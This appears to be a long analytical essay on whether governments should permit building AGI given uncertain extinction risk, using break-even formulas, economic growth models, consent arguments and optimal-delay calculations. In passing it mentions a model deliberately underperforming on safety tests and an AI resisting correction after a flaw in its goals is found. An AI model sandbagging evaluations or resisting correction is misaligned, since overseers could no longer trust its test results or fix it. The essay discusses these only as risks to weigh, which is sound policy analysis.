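A government that lets companies build AGI is also acting on an estimate that the risk is low enough to accept. Reasonable people reject that estimate, and its defenders also struggle to find comparable cases. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* points to past panics about the printing press and radio, but the dispute is about whether AGI is comparable to those technologies. The Washington Post's editorial on the September warnings, quoted in The Week, asked for "humility and patience", but in practice a patient government would be letting the companies continue.

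Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that only restriction takes away anyone's freedom. That is a good reason to presume in favor of liberty when an activity endangers nobody else, but when it endangers others, liberal states often put the burden of proof on those who want to do it. Drug companies, for example, must show that a medicine is safe before selling it. If building AGI exposes bystanders to a real chance of death, their freedom is at stake as well as the company's. So governments can't decide who bears the burden of proof without some view of how dangerous AGI is, and the principle was supposed to let them avoid taking one.

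A rough estimate may also be enough, because a government only needs to know whether the true risk of catastrophe is above or below the break-even risk, the probability at which building and refraining have equal expected value. If the break-even risk were 0.1 per cent, the superforecasters' estimate and Yudkowsky's would both be above it, and their disagreement wouldn't affect the decision. If it were 10 per cent, the disagreement would matter, because the superforecasters' estimate would be below it and Yudkowsky's above.

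Another reason to use numbers, according to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, is that they force people to state their assumptions. In California, oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen and government agencies argued for decades about what to do with old offshore oil platforms. Once they had a model that set out the assumptions and options, 20 of the 22 organizations agreed on one plan, and the legislature made it law. People can measure far more about an oil platform than about a superintelligence, so a model of AI risk is unlikely to produce that much agreement, but it could still show the parties which assumption they disagree about.

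In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried he ought to be. Until recently he had worried more about climate change, but the stakes are so high that he wants as many people as possible to think seriously about the risk from AI. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

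Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of multiplication. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. The comparison is fair when the probability is one in a trillion, but much less so at 1 per cent, since few people would board an aircraft with a 1 per cent chance of crashing. A government could also accept Gowers's argument for AI safety research in full and still build AGI, because the research costs little and does no great harm if the danger turns out to be imaginary, whereas giving up AGI could mean losing large benefits.

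The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* asks the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war, but it mentions no probability and doesn't say whether anyone should stop building AGI. According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 473* (2026), the research organization RAND recommends that the United States keep its options open by paying now for ways to monitor computing power, technology to verify agreements and plans for a crisis. These policies are useful across a wide range of estimates of the risk, but the government still permits companies to keep building while it prepares.

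### Three rules for deciding

Suppose the government knows only that the risk is between 1 and 95 per cent. As in the earlier example, a world with AGI is worth 100 if humanity survives, a world without AGI is worth 90 and extinction is worth 0. Assume for now that no rival will build AGI. The break-even risk is then 10 per cent.

The government could choose a midpoint and compare expected values. Halfway between 1 and 95 is 48 per cent, which makes building worth 52, far less than 90. But there are other midpoints. Forecasters sometimes combine estimates with the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product:

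√(0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 0.097

If the government puts the probability of extinction at 9.7 per cent, building is worth 90.3, so it should build. If it takes the geometric mean of the odds instead, the midpoint is about 30 per cent and it should not build. Its decision would depend on a choice of formula unfamiliar to most ministers.

Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is about 1.6 per cent, and Bates thinks that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3 per cent. This could be right and building could still be a mistake. Suppose there are nine chances in ten that the risk is 1 per cent, and one chance in ten that it is 95 per cent. The probability of extinction is then the ordinary average, weighted by those chances:

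0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 95% = 10.4%

This is just above the break-even risk, so the government should refrain, even though the risk is probably only 1 per cent. More than nine tenths of the danger comes from the estimate that is probably wrong. The ordinary average is therefore the right one for this decision, but calculating it requires a weight for each estimate, which a range from 1 to 95 per cent doesn't provide.

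The worst-case rule does not require the government to weight the estimates. The government takes the highest credible estimate and chooses whichever option does better on it. At 95 per cent, building is worth 5, so it does not build. The drawback is that the decision depends entirely on the most pessimistic expert. Some researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey answered 100 per cent, and a government that counted them as credible would never build.

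A stricter version of the rule forbids anything that could conceivably end in extinction, however unlikely. That would rule out crossing the street, which has a minute chance of leading to a global catastrophe, much as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war.

A precautionary rule requires whoever wants to take a risk to prove that it is small. One version forbids building AGI until developers show that the risk is below a limit, such as 2 per cent. As long as serious estimates go up to 95 per cent, developers can't show this, so building remains forbidden. A single frightened expert can't block building, because the government can decide that the developers have answered her. If better evidence narrowed the range to between 1 and 5 per cent, the rule would still forbid building, because the risk could be above the limit.

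| Rule | Estimates from 1% to 95% | Estimates from 1% to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, halfway point | Refrain (building is worth 52) | Build (97) |
| Expected value, geometric mean | Build (90.3) | Build (97.8) |
| Worst case, highest estimate | Refrain (5) | Build (95) |
| Precaution, 2% limit | Refrain | Refrain |

Each rule can lead to a mistake, but on these values a government loses much less by being too cautious than by being too bold. If the true risk is 1 per cent, a government that refrains loses 9 points, because building was worth 99 and refraining 90. If the true risk is 95 per cent, a government that builds loses 85 points.

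Someone who expects AGI to end disease and poverty might disagree with these values and think a world without AGI is worth only 20. Refraining when the risk is 1 per cent would then lose 79 points, while building when it is 95 per cent would lose 15. The halfway point would now favor building, by 52 to 20, but the worst-case and precautionary rules would still forbid it. Anyone who expects that much from AGI could lose a great deal by following those two rules. The rules are also less cautious than they look if restraint could backfire in the way Grossi describes, because refraining would then carry some risk of extinction too.

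### Consent to an imposed risk

Even a gamble with good odds may be wrong if the gambler is staking other people's lives. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) asks the reader to imagine riding in a taxi with two close relatives as a bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would refuse, because the jump would save only five minutes and carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car.

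Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, which was then about to come out. He finds three main differences: nobody has a reliable probability for the AI, the stakes are far greater on both sides, and the driver at least asks his passengers. He thinks all three strengthen Altman's duty of restraint. That is doubtful for the second, because AI might save many lives. The benefit in the taxi is only five minutes, so the example makes refusal seem easier than it is.

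Häggström accepts that some risks are too small to worry about, such as a one-in-10³⁰ chance of catastrophe. At one in a million, the expected number of deaths among eight billion people is 8,000, which he finds a serious objection but not a decisive one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has called the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI that person's "Faust parameter", and has put his own at 2 per cent. Häggström declines to give his, but it is well below the present risk, which he judges to be in double digits. He warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model, because with a 2 per cent risk every time, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

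The simplest rule for imposing a risk on someone is that they must agree to it. Doctors follow this rule when they let a patient refuse an operation. The strongest objection is that it would let any one person veto a project that affects the whole public, which would have prevented most of the technology that has made people richer. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, thinks that anything short of a veto isn't informed consent, because individuals can't opt out.

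Hansson has proposed a different test. Each person has a right not to be put at risk, but others may override it if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can pass, because the people whom drivers endanger also benefit from a society with cars. Whether building AGI passes depends on who gets the benefits and how large the risk is, so applying the test still requires a judgement about the disputed probabilities. Building AGI would hardly be to anyone's advantage at a 50 per cent chance of extinction, but it might be to nearly everyone's at 0.01 per cent if the gains were widely shared.

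Häggström looks instead to collective consent through democracy. He would want elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it, and he wrote in 2025 that neither condition held. This would answer the veto objection, since a majority can bind a minority. Voters can also accept or refuse a gamble whose odds nobody knows, so the experts don't have to agree first. But Americans are only about 4 per cent of the people an American AGI would put at risk, and they can't consent for the rest by voting in their own elections.

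Opinion polls give some idea of what voters would say. Häggström believes that a silent majority in the West wants to slow the race to superintelligence, and cites press reports on American opinion from 2023 and British opinion from 2025. The American survey of September 2026 is consistent with that, but someone who thinks AI is developing too quickly might still accept a 1 per cent risk for the sake of new medicines. To find out, a pollster would have to specify both the risk and the benefit in the question.

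### Igniting the atmosphere

Physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, faced a similar choice. They worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the air and end life on Earth. Most of them thought this very unlikely, but because the stakes were so high, three of them, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, examined the problem more closely. They calculated that the heated air would always lose energy as radiation faster than fusing nitrogen nuclei released it, so the reaction should die away.

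Their report nevertheless ends by calling for more work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". Häggström quotes this sentence and adds that the project went ahead with the first test, in July 1945, despite the remaining doubt. But the report he cites dates from 1946, so the people who approved the test could not have read it beforehand. The sentence shows that some doubt remained a year later, and there was probably at least as much before the test.

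People usually quote three in a million as the risk the Manhattan Project would tolerate. The figure comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 account of her interview with Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory, who she reported would have stopped the work if the chance had been higher. This is one person's report of another's memory, published fourteen years after the test. The physicists' own report compares gains and losses of energy and gives no probability, so it is doubtful that anyone applied such a limit in 1945. If someone did, Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk from AI would exceed that limit by a factor of more than 30,000.

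The case also shows that people can assess an unprecedented danger if they have a good theory. The Manhattan Project had nuclear physics, and AI researchers have nothing equivalent. Narayanan and Kapoor take the lack of a theory as a reason not to restrict AI. A government could as easily take it as a reason to wait until somebody has one, since the physicists would have had a much weaker case for the test without their calculation.

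Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, added that the risks needed further research, and released it. The wording is similar, but OpenAI could rely only on tests of the model. No set of tests can cover every situation that will arise once a model is in use, and a sufficiently capable model might deliberately do badly on them.

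## How high a risk makes building irrational for a single decision-maker

Suppose a government has no rival, must either build AGI now or never build it, and knows the probability that building it would kill everyone. Whether that probability is high enough to make building irrational depends on how much the government could gain and how much it could lose.

### The break-even formula

Let p be the probability of extinction if the government builds. Let B be the benefit if AGI goes well, meaning how much better the world would be than one without AGI. Let L be the loss if it goes badly, meaning how much better a world without AGI would have been than extinction. Building then has an expected gain of (1 − p) × B and an expected loss of p × L, and the government breaks even when these are equal:

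(1 − p) × B = p × L

Solving for p gives the break-even risk:

p = B / (B + L)

A government that maximizes expected value should build AGI if the risk of extinction is below this probability and refrain if it is above. In the earlier example, with values of 100 for a world with AGI, 90 for one without it and 0 for extinction, B is 10 and L is 90, so the break-even risk is 10 per cent. Only the ratio of B to L matters, so the government doesn't need an absolute measure of how good either world is.

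By the same formula, building at a risk of p makes sense only if the benefit is at least p / (1 − p) times the loss.

| Risk if the government builds | Smallest benefit that justifies building |
|---|---|
| 95% | 19 times the loss |
| 50% | Equal to the loss |
| 10% | One ninth of the loss |
| 1% | One ninety-ninth of the loss |

Someone who accepts a 95 per cent risk of extinction and wants to build must think that success would be more than 19 times as good as extinction would be bad. If they put the risk at 1 per cent and want to refrain, they must think extinction would be more than 99 times as bad as success would be good. The same ratios would apply to two rival states that shared both outcomes and decided together.

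The loss is smaller if people survive the catastrophe. If humans lived on without control over their future, and that world were worth 45, L would be 45 and the break-even risk would rise to 18 per cent. A fate worse than extinction would lower the break-even risk. An estimate of "doom" that combines several such outcomes must therefore be paired with the average loss across them.

### Whether extinction is as bad as success is good

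At even odds, which is Geoffrey Irving's estimate for superintelligence, the government should refrain only if the loss from extinction, L, is at least as large as the benefit of success, B. B can exceed L even though extinction takes away everything. If extinction has a value of zero, L is the whole value of the world without AGI, and B is larger if AGI would make the world more than twice as good as it would otherwise have been.

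Few people in good health would risk death on a coin toss to win a fortune, however large. A patient with a year to live might well accept an operation with even odds of survival if success meant another thirty years. So how much risk it is rational to accept depends partly on whether AGI would mainly make people richer or help them live longer.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) calculates how much danger would be worth accepting for each kind of benefit. In his first model, people can run an advanced AI for as many years as they like. Each year raises consumption, the average person's spending on goods and services, by 10 per cent, but carries a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity. Jones says he made up the 1 per cent figure. By comparison, American incomes have grown by about 2 per cent a year over the past 150 years. If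 humanity survives until people stop the AI, they keep their higher consumption forever.

Comparing the gain with the danger requires a monetary value for life. American estimates put the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by 10 per cent but carries a 1 per cent risk of losing that year of life, an expected loss of 6 per cent of a year's consumption. On these figures, people should switch it on. If the annual risk were 2 per cent, the expected loss would be 12 per cent, and they should never start.

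With a 1 per cent risk, people should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the loss from the risk then equals the gain. They reach that point as they get richer, since life becomes more valuable and extra consumption adds less to it. How soon depends on how quickly additional consumption loses its value (the curvature of utility), which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. When γ is 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling.

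| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

*At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, compares the first row with the past 40 years, when American output per person only doubled. Jones told the institute he is surprised that people with log utility would take a one-in-three chance of killing everyone, even for so large a gain.

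Under the break-even formula, the risk worth taking depends heavily on the ceiling. In units where a year of an average American's life today is worth 6, the ceiling is 7 if γ is 2. Even unlimited wealth could add only 1, while extinction would take away 6, so the break-even risk would be one in seven, or about 14 per cent. If γ is 1, there is no ceiling, but consumption would have to rise about 400-fold before the break-even risk reached 50 per cent. On either assumption, it is hard to justify a 50 per cent risk of extinction by any ordinary increase in wealth.

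In his second model, Jones assumes that the danger comes all at once, when people first use the AI. If they survive, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent, or becomes infinite immediately. He also gives later years less weight than earlier ones. The table gives the highest risk worth taking, first if life expectancy stays at 100 years and then if AI doubles it to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespans |
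|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption is worth little more than fast growth when γ is 2 or 3, because both bring people close to the ceiling on well-being. The limit of 7.1 per cent is half the 14 per cent calculated above because people would also get richer without AI. After discounting, ordinary growth would provide about half of the one unit of well-being left below the ceiling. This leaves a benefit of 0.5 from AI and a loss of 6.5 from extinction.

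If γ is 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones calls this "unappealing" and notes that much of economics assumes a γ above 1. But the evidence for γ comes largely from how people spread their spending over their lives and how they respond to small gambles with money, so applying it to a gamble with everyone's life is a large extrapolation.

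People with different incomes would also disagree about the gamble. A poor person gains more from an extra dollar than a rich person does, so in this model the world's poorest people should be more willing than rich Americans to risk extinction for growth. That is true only if the growth reaches them, which the model assumes by giving everyone the same consumption.

### Why longer lives raise the limit

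Doubling lifespans raises the break-even risk from 4.9 to 29.0 per cent when γ is 2. Medicine adds years of life and extinction removes them, so the gain and the loss can be compared directly. An extra decade of healthy life may be worth about as much as the one before it, whereas a second television is worth less to its owner than the first. For someone with 40 years left who would gain another 40 of the same quality, the gain equals the loss and the break-even risk is 50 per cent. The limits in the table are lower mainly because the extra years come late and Jones discounts them.

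Even odds could therefore be acceptable to someone who expects AGI to at least double the length of human life and who values a distant year as much as a near one. That is a lot to expect. The benefit must also come from AGI itself. If scientists could find the same cures with narrower AI tools, those cures would belong in L instead of B, because they would exist without AGI. Moving them lowers the break-even risk because it both reduces B and increases L.

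The calculation also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person has the same chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that counting it as worse would lower the limits. A commenter in *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* argues that the paper ignores the real arguments against extinction and so "massively overvalues options that risk extinction". This objection is strongest against the first model, where the number of people and the length of the future cancel out.

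### A limit below 1 per cent

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much stricter limit with the same kind of model. They consider transformative AI, which does every economically valuable task better than humans, a somewhat more demanding standard than AGI. In their model, this AI takes over the main decisions in the economy, and growth rises from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year. People live in abundance if its goals fit human flourishing, but everyone dies at once if they don't. With a γ of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a planner acting for all of humanity should build it only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28 per cent, which is lower than even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent.

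They also consider later dangers, such as an AI that starts with good goals but resists correction when people discover a flaw in them. If this would kill everyone after 50 years, the planner should accept at most a 1.2 per cent chance of it, assuming almost no risk of immediate extinction. If extinction were certain, building would be worthwhile only if extinction came at least 196 years after the AI took over. If the danger kept rising with consumption, the planner should never build.

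These results depend even more on γ than the earlier ones. The limit on the immediate risk rises from 0.28 to 45 per cent with log utility, and falls to about one in 87,000 with a γ of 2. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5 because most estimates of individual risk aversion are above 1, but they admit that nobody knows whether such estimates describe how humanity should treat its own extinction. They also point out that the decision may be made by a few political leaders or chief executives, who may be unusually willing to gamble.

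Their limit at a γ of 2 is thousands of times lower than the 4.9 per cent in the other model, mostly because their results imply a much higher value of life. They imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would have no value, which puts people so close to the ceiling that growth can hardly improve their lives. At a γ of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, instead of the six years that Jones uses. For an American who spends $40,000 a year, that is $17 million for one year of life.

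If we use the value of six in their calculation and change nothing else, the limit rises from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent. Building would then be rational at Evan Hubinger's estimate of just over 10 per cent, which is well above the lower limit. The value of six is better supported because it is based on what people and agencies actually pay to reduce the risk of death. But those payments concern small risks to individuals, and accepting a dangerous job for higher wages doesn't show that a person would risk her children and everyone else for the same pay.

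### How much to spend on reducing the risk

A government that is going to build AGI, or allow it, can use the same value of life to decide how much to spend on making AGI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output to limit a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of those it threatened. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the average American produces in a year.

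That is only what safety would be worth, and spending may not make AI much safer. In his main example, AI carries a one-time 1 per cent risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. He finds that Americans should spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for ten years, or about $13,400 per person per year, which would reduce the risk to 0.67 per cent. If the initial risk were only 0.5 per cent, they should still spend 8.3 per cent of output.

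Nobody knows how well such spending would work, so Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of output. It was zero in about a third of the simulations, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In about two thirds, it was at least 1 per cent.

Growiec and Prettner's estimates are higher still. Even with log utility, their planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because consumption in their model grows by 30 per cent a year, so even after the cut it would reach its original level in about seven years. They cite estimates that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020 and had about 400 people working on alignment in 2022. Both numbers have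 surely grown, but spending would have to be very far above the 2020 level to approach 1 per cent of output.

An argument for spending more on safety doesn't justify building. If spending can halve a 50 per cent risk, the remaining 25 per cent is still far above the 4.9 per cent limit for fast growth alone. At a γ of 2, that risk would be acceptable only if AI also made lives much longer. Without that gain, the government would do better to spend the money but not build, or to wait until research had reduced the risk further.

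### Present people and future generations

So far the loss has mostly meant the lives of people who already exist. If only they count, the break-even risk depends on their age. If AGI would add 40 healthy years to everyone's life unless it killed them, then, ignoring discounting, a person with 10 years left would stand to gain 40 years or lose 10, so her break-even risk is 80 per cent. A child with 70 years left would stand to gain 40 or lose 70, which gives about 36 per cent. Elderly ministers who thought only of themselves could therefore reasonably accept a risk that is too high for their grandchildren.

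Counting future generations makes extinction a much greater loss, but it makes building AGI harder to justify only if future people would do nearly as well without it. Suppose there will be ten generations, including ours, each worth 1 with present lifespans and 2 with doubled lifespans.

If only AGI can double lifespans, the world without it is worth 10 and the world with it is worth 20. The benefit and the loss are both 10, so the break-even risk is 50 per cent, the same as if we counted only the present generation. But if ordinary medical research would double lifespans in time for the next generation, the world without AGI is worth 19, because only our generation misses out. The benefit is then 1, the loss is 19 and the break-even risk is 5 per cent.

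The same thing happens in Jones's second model when he gives the future more weight. If AI provides infinite consumption but doesn't affect lifespans, the limit at a γ of 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. It would approach zero if he stopped discounting altogether, because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the same ceiling, so they would be risking an endless future only to get there somewhat sooner.

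If AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the limit from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent. This result depends on the model's fixed birth rate, which means that a lower death rate makes the population grow half a percentage point faster every year. After a thousand years there would be about 150 times as many people as without AI. Most of the benefit therefore comes from there being more people. Someone who wants to make people's lives better, but doesn't think a larger population is better in itself, has no reason to accept a 91 per cent risk on these grounds.

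Jones replies with a version in which the same number of people are born every year. If their lives become twice as long, twice as many people are alive at any time, and someone who adds up everyone's well-being should accept up to a 50 per cent risk. This removes the worry about endless population growth, but it still assumes that medicine would never double lifespans without AGI.

The discount rate has opposite effects in Growiec and Prettner's results too, depending on γ. With log utility and growth of 30 per cent, lowering the rate from 5 to 0.2 per cent a year raises the tolerable risk from 34 to 88 per cent, because growth keeps improving life without limit. With a γ of 1.5, the same change lowers the tolerable risk from 0.28 to 0.08 per cent. A lower discount rate strengthens the case for building if the advantage of having AGI lasts, but weakens it if a world without AGI would eventually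 have caught up.

Counting future people has a simpler effect on the case for safety spending, because that spending doesn't require giving up AGI. When Jones adds one future generation as large as the present one, optimal spending rises from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of output.

### Whether later dangers reduce the loss

The value of the future also depends on how long humanity would survive without AGI. In *High risk, low reward* (summarized by Riley Harris for the Effective Altruism Forum), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who believe extinction risk is high should put less value on averting any single catastrophe. Averting one disaster saves less of the future if we face an equally likely one in each century that follows.

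His simplest model gives every century the same value and the same risk of extinction, r. If a century counts only when humanity survives it, the expected future is worth (1 − r) / r centuries, which is four centuries at a risk of 20 per cent and 49 at 2 per cent. Eliminating the risk in the present century alone raises these numbers to five and 50, a gain of one century in both cases. Halving the present century's risk adds half a century, whether the risk falls from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1.

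Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing extinction risk is overwhelmingly more important than anything else, such as fighting poverty. He accepts that it may be one of several important causes. Saving a century in which billions of people live would still matter a great deal. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), subtitled "Acknowledging Extinction Risk Reduces the Incentive to Prevent It", would push his argument further.

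The usual reply is that we live in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will end. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one, the expected future is worth 800 centuries. Eliminating this century's risk would raise that to 1,000, a gain of 200 centuries instead of one.

Harris describes three reasons to expect the danger to fall, but Thorstad finds none of them convincing. One is that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, but nobody has stated this claim precisely enough to test it. Another is that settlers on other planets would survive a disaster on Earth. Settling other planets would help against an asteroid, but probably not against a misaligned AI, which could follow the settlers.

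Thorstad takes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In it, risk rises as an economy grows, then falls as people become rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Later work on this model suggests that faster growth could be safer because it would shorten the dangerous period. Thorstad objects that the worst dangers probably come from new technology, not from consumption, and that extra spending on safety may not be enough. Real societies may also spend less than they should, which would be unsurprising given how little they have spent on AI safety.

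One reader of the summary complained that Thorstad discusses AGI only in a footnote, even though many people believe in the time of perils mainly because they expect a well-aligned superintelligence to protect humanity from other risks. Another reader defended the omission, saying that this hope is popular in a few circles and "severely unproven". The omission matters a great deal for a government deciding whether to build AGI, because the time of perils can favor either building or not building it, depending on what ends the perils.

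Suppose a safe AGI would bring early benefits worth one century, and that the table's extinction risks come from causes other than AGI.

| Risk from other causes | Future without AGI, in centuries | Benefit of safe AGI, in centuries | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in every century, with or without AGI | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 20% in this century and 0.1% afterward, with or without AGI | 800 | 1 | 0.12% |
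| 20% in every century without AGI, 0.1% with it | 4 | 996 | 99.6% |

If the danger of extinction from other causes passes without AGI, humanity has a long future to lose and should accept almost no risk in building AGI. If that danger never passes, humanity has less to lose, which is how Thorstad's argument makes building AGI easier to justify. If only AGI can end the danger, nearly any risk in building it looks worth taking, because humanity would otherwise last only a few more centuries.

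The last case requires a very high risk of extinction from other causes. Growiec and Prettner estimate that natural disasters alone would leave humanity at least a few hundred thousand years, and that nuclear and biological weapons might cut this by a factor of ten or a hundred. Even a hundredfold cut would leave a few thousand years, or a risk of a few per cent per century. They think misaligned AI could reduce it to decades.

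In their model, a constant risk from other causes has the same effect as a higher discount rate. A risk that implies an expected future of 3,000 years would raise a discount rate of 3 per cent to only about 3.03 per cent. A government that discounts the future as economists usually do can therefore almost ignore Thorstad's argument, because it already gives little weight to the centuries he is writing about.

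## Building later instead of now or never

The break-even formula compares building AGI now with never building it. A government could also build it later, by a safer method, and that option can change what we should conclude from a high risk. Suppose, as before, that a world with AGI is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. Building now carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction, and twenty more years of research would lower the risk to 5 per cent. If we ignore any losses from waiting, the values are as follows.

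| Choice | If a world without AGI is worth 90 | If a world without AGI is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 80 | 80 |
| Never build | 90 | 20 |
| Build in twenty years | 95 | 95 |

Someone who values a world without AGI at only 20 should prefer building now to never building. But waiting would be even better for her, unless the delay itself lost her more than 15 points. Someone who values a world without AGI at 90 should refuse to build now, but has no reason to want a permanent ban.

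Katja Grace makes the same point with her comparison to the man driving to work at 200 miles an hour. She objects to weighing doom against utopia as if they came as a package, because a slower way of building AI might bring the same benefits. She thinks people make this mistake partly because they talk about AI as one thing we can have more or less of, when developers could build many different things.

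People who expect the most from AGI should be especially unwilling to pursue it carelessly, because they have the most to lose if it goes wrong. Under the break-even formula, a larger benefit justifies a larger risk, but when waiting is possible, it can instead be a reason to take more care. Grace accepts that someone might show every other route to be bad or impossible, but she doubts that most people who weigh doom against utopia have checked.

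### When another year of waiting pays

If AGI could cure disease and aging, waiting to build it would mean deaths that it could have prevented. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.8 per cent of everyone alive.

Suppose that only people now alive count, and that all they want is to reach a world in which AGI has gone well. Let p be the risk of extinction if the government builds now, d the share of people who die each year, and f the amount by which a year's delay would lower the risk. If the government builds now, a person's chance of a good outcome is 1 − p. If it waits, she has to survive the year and then survive the launch, so waiting is better when

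(1 − d) × (1 − p + f) > 1 − p

Since d and f are both small, we can ignore their product, which leaves

f > d × (1 − p)

Another year of delay is therefore worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk by more than the yearly death rate times the chance of success.

| Risk if the government builds now | Fall needed to justify a year's delay | Share of the risk that this removes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.04 points | 0.04% |
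| 50% | 0.4 points | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.72 points | 7% |
| 1% | 0.79 points | 79% |

The higher the risk of extinction, the less safety progress is needed to justify a delay, because a year of waiting harms only people who would have survived the launch. At a risk of 95 per cent, nineteen out of twenty people who die during the delay would have died anyway when the AGI killed everyone. Someone who thinks the risk is that high should support a delay even if she expects safety research to go very badly. But if the risk is well below 0.8 per cent, a year's delay can't be worthwhile, even if it removes all the danger.

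The rule applies to one year at a time, but research may progress unevenly. About 8 per cent of people would die during a ten-year delay. With a 50 per cent risk of extinction, the delay would be worthwhile if research lowered that risk by a little over four percentage points, even if the whole reduction came in the final year.

The rule also gives no value to the ordinary years people live while they wait. Counting those years would favor delay somewhat. The rule assumes that AGI would save everyone who dies in the meantime, which exaggerates the harm of delay if some of them would have died anyway. And it leaves out any preference for having good things sooner.

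The largest omission is future generations. Humanity can still reach a good outcome when people die and others take their place, but not if a disaster destroys civilization before anyone builds AGI. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the risk of such a disaster. The same rule applies, with the yearly chance of disaster in place of the death rate. If that chance were, for illustration, 0.1 per cent, and AGI had even odds of causing extinction, a delay would have to lower the extinction risk by just 0.05 percentage points a year to be worthwhile. Binder was nevertheless surprised at how easily accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity, and warned that selfish actors would rationally accept more.

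### Bostrom's case for speed and a short pause

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient whose heart disease will be fatal without surgery. The patient might die on the operating table, but he might also die while waiting for a better surgeon. Bostrom rejects the comparison between AGI and Russian roulette. He counts only people who are alive now and leaves future generations for later work. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* already included the idea that this perspective favors speed, according to a reading group's summary, *Superintelligence 27*.

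He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent of them would die each year, and they would live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching it would then increase life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97 per cent. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

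Bostrom then allows a delay, during which research removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk every year. The best delay is the one that gives people the longest life expectancy.

| Share of the risk removed each year | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31.4 years |
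| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom prints 14.3 years where this table has 31.4. A reader who reran the model found the misprint.)

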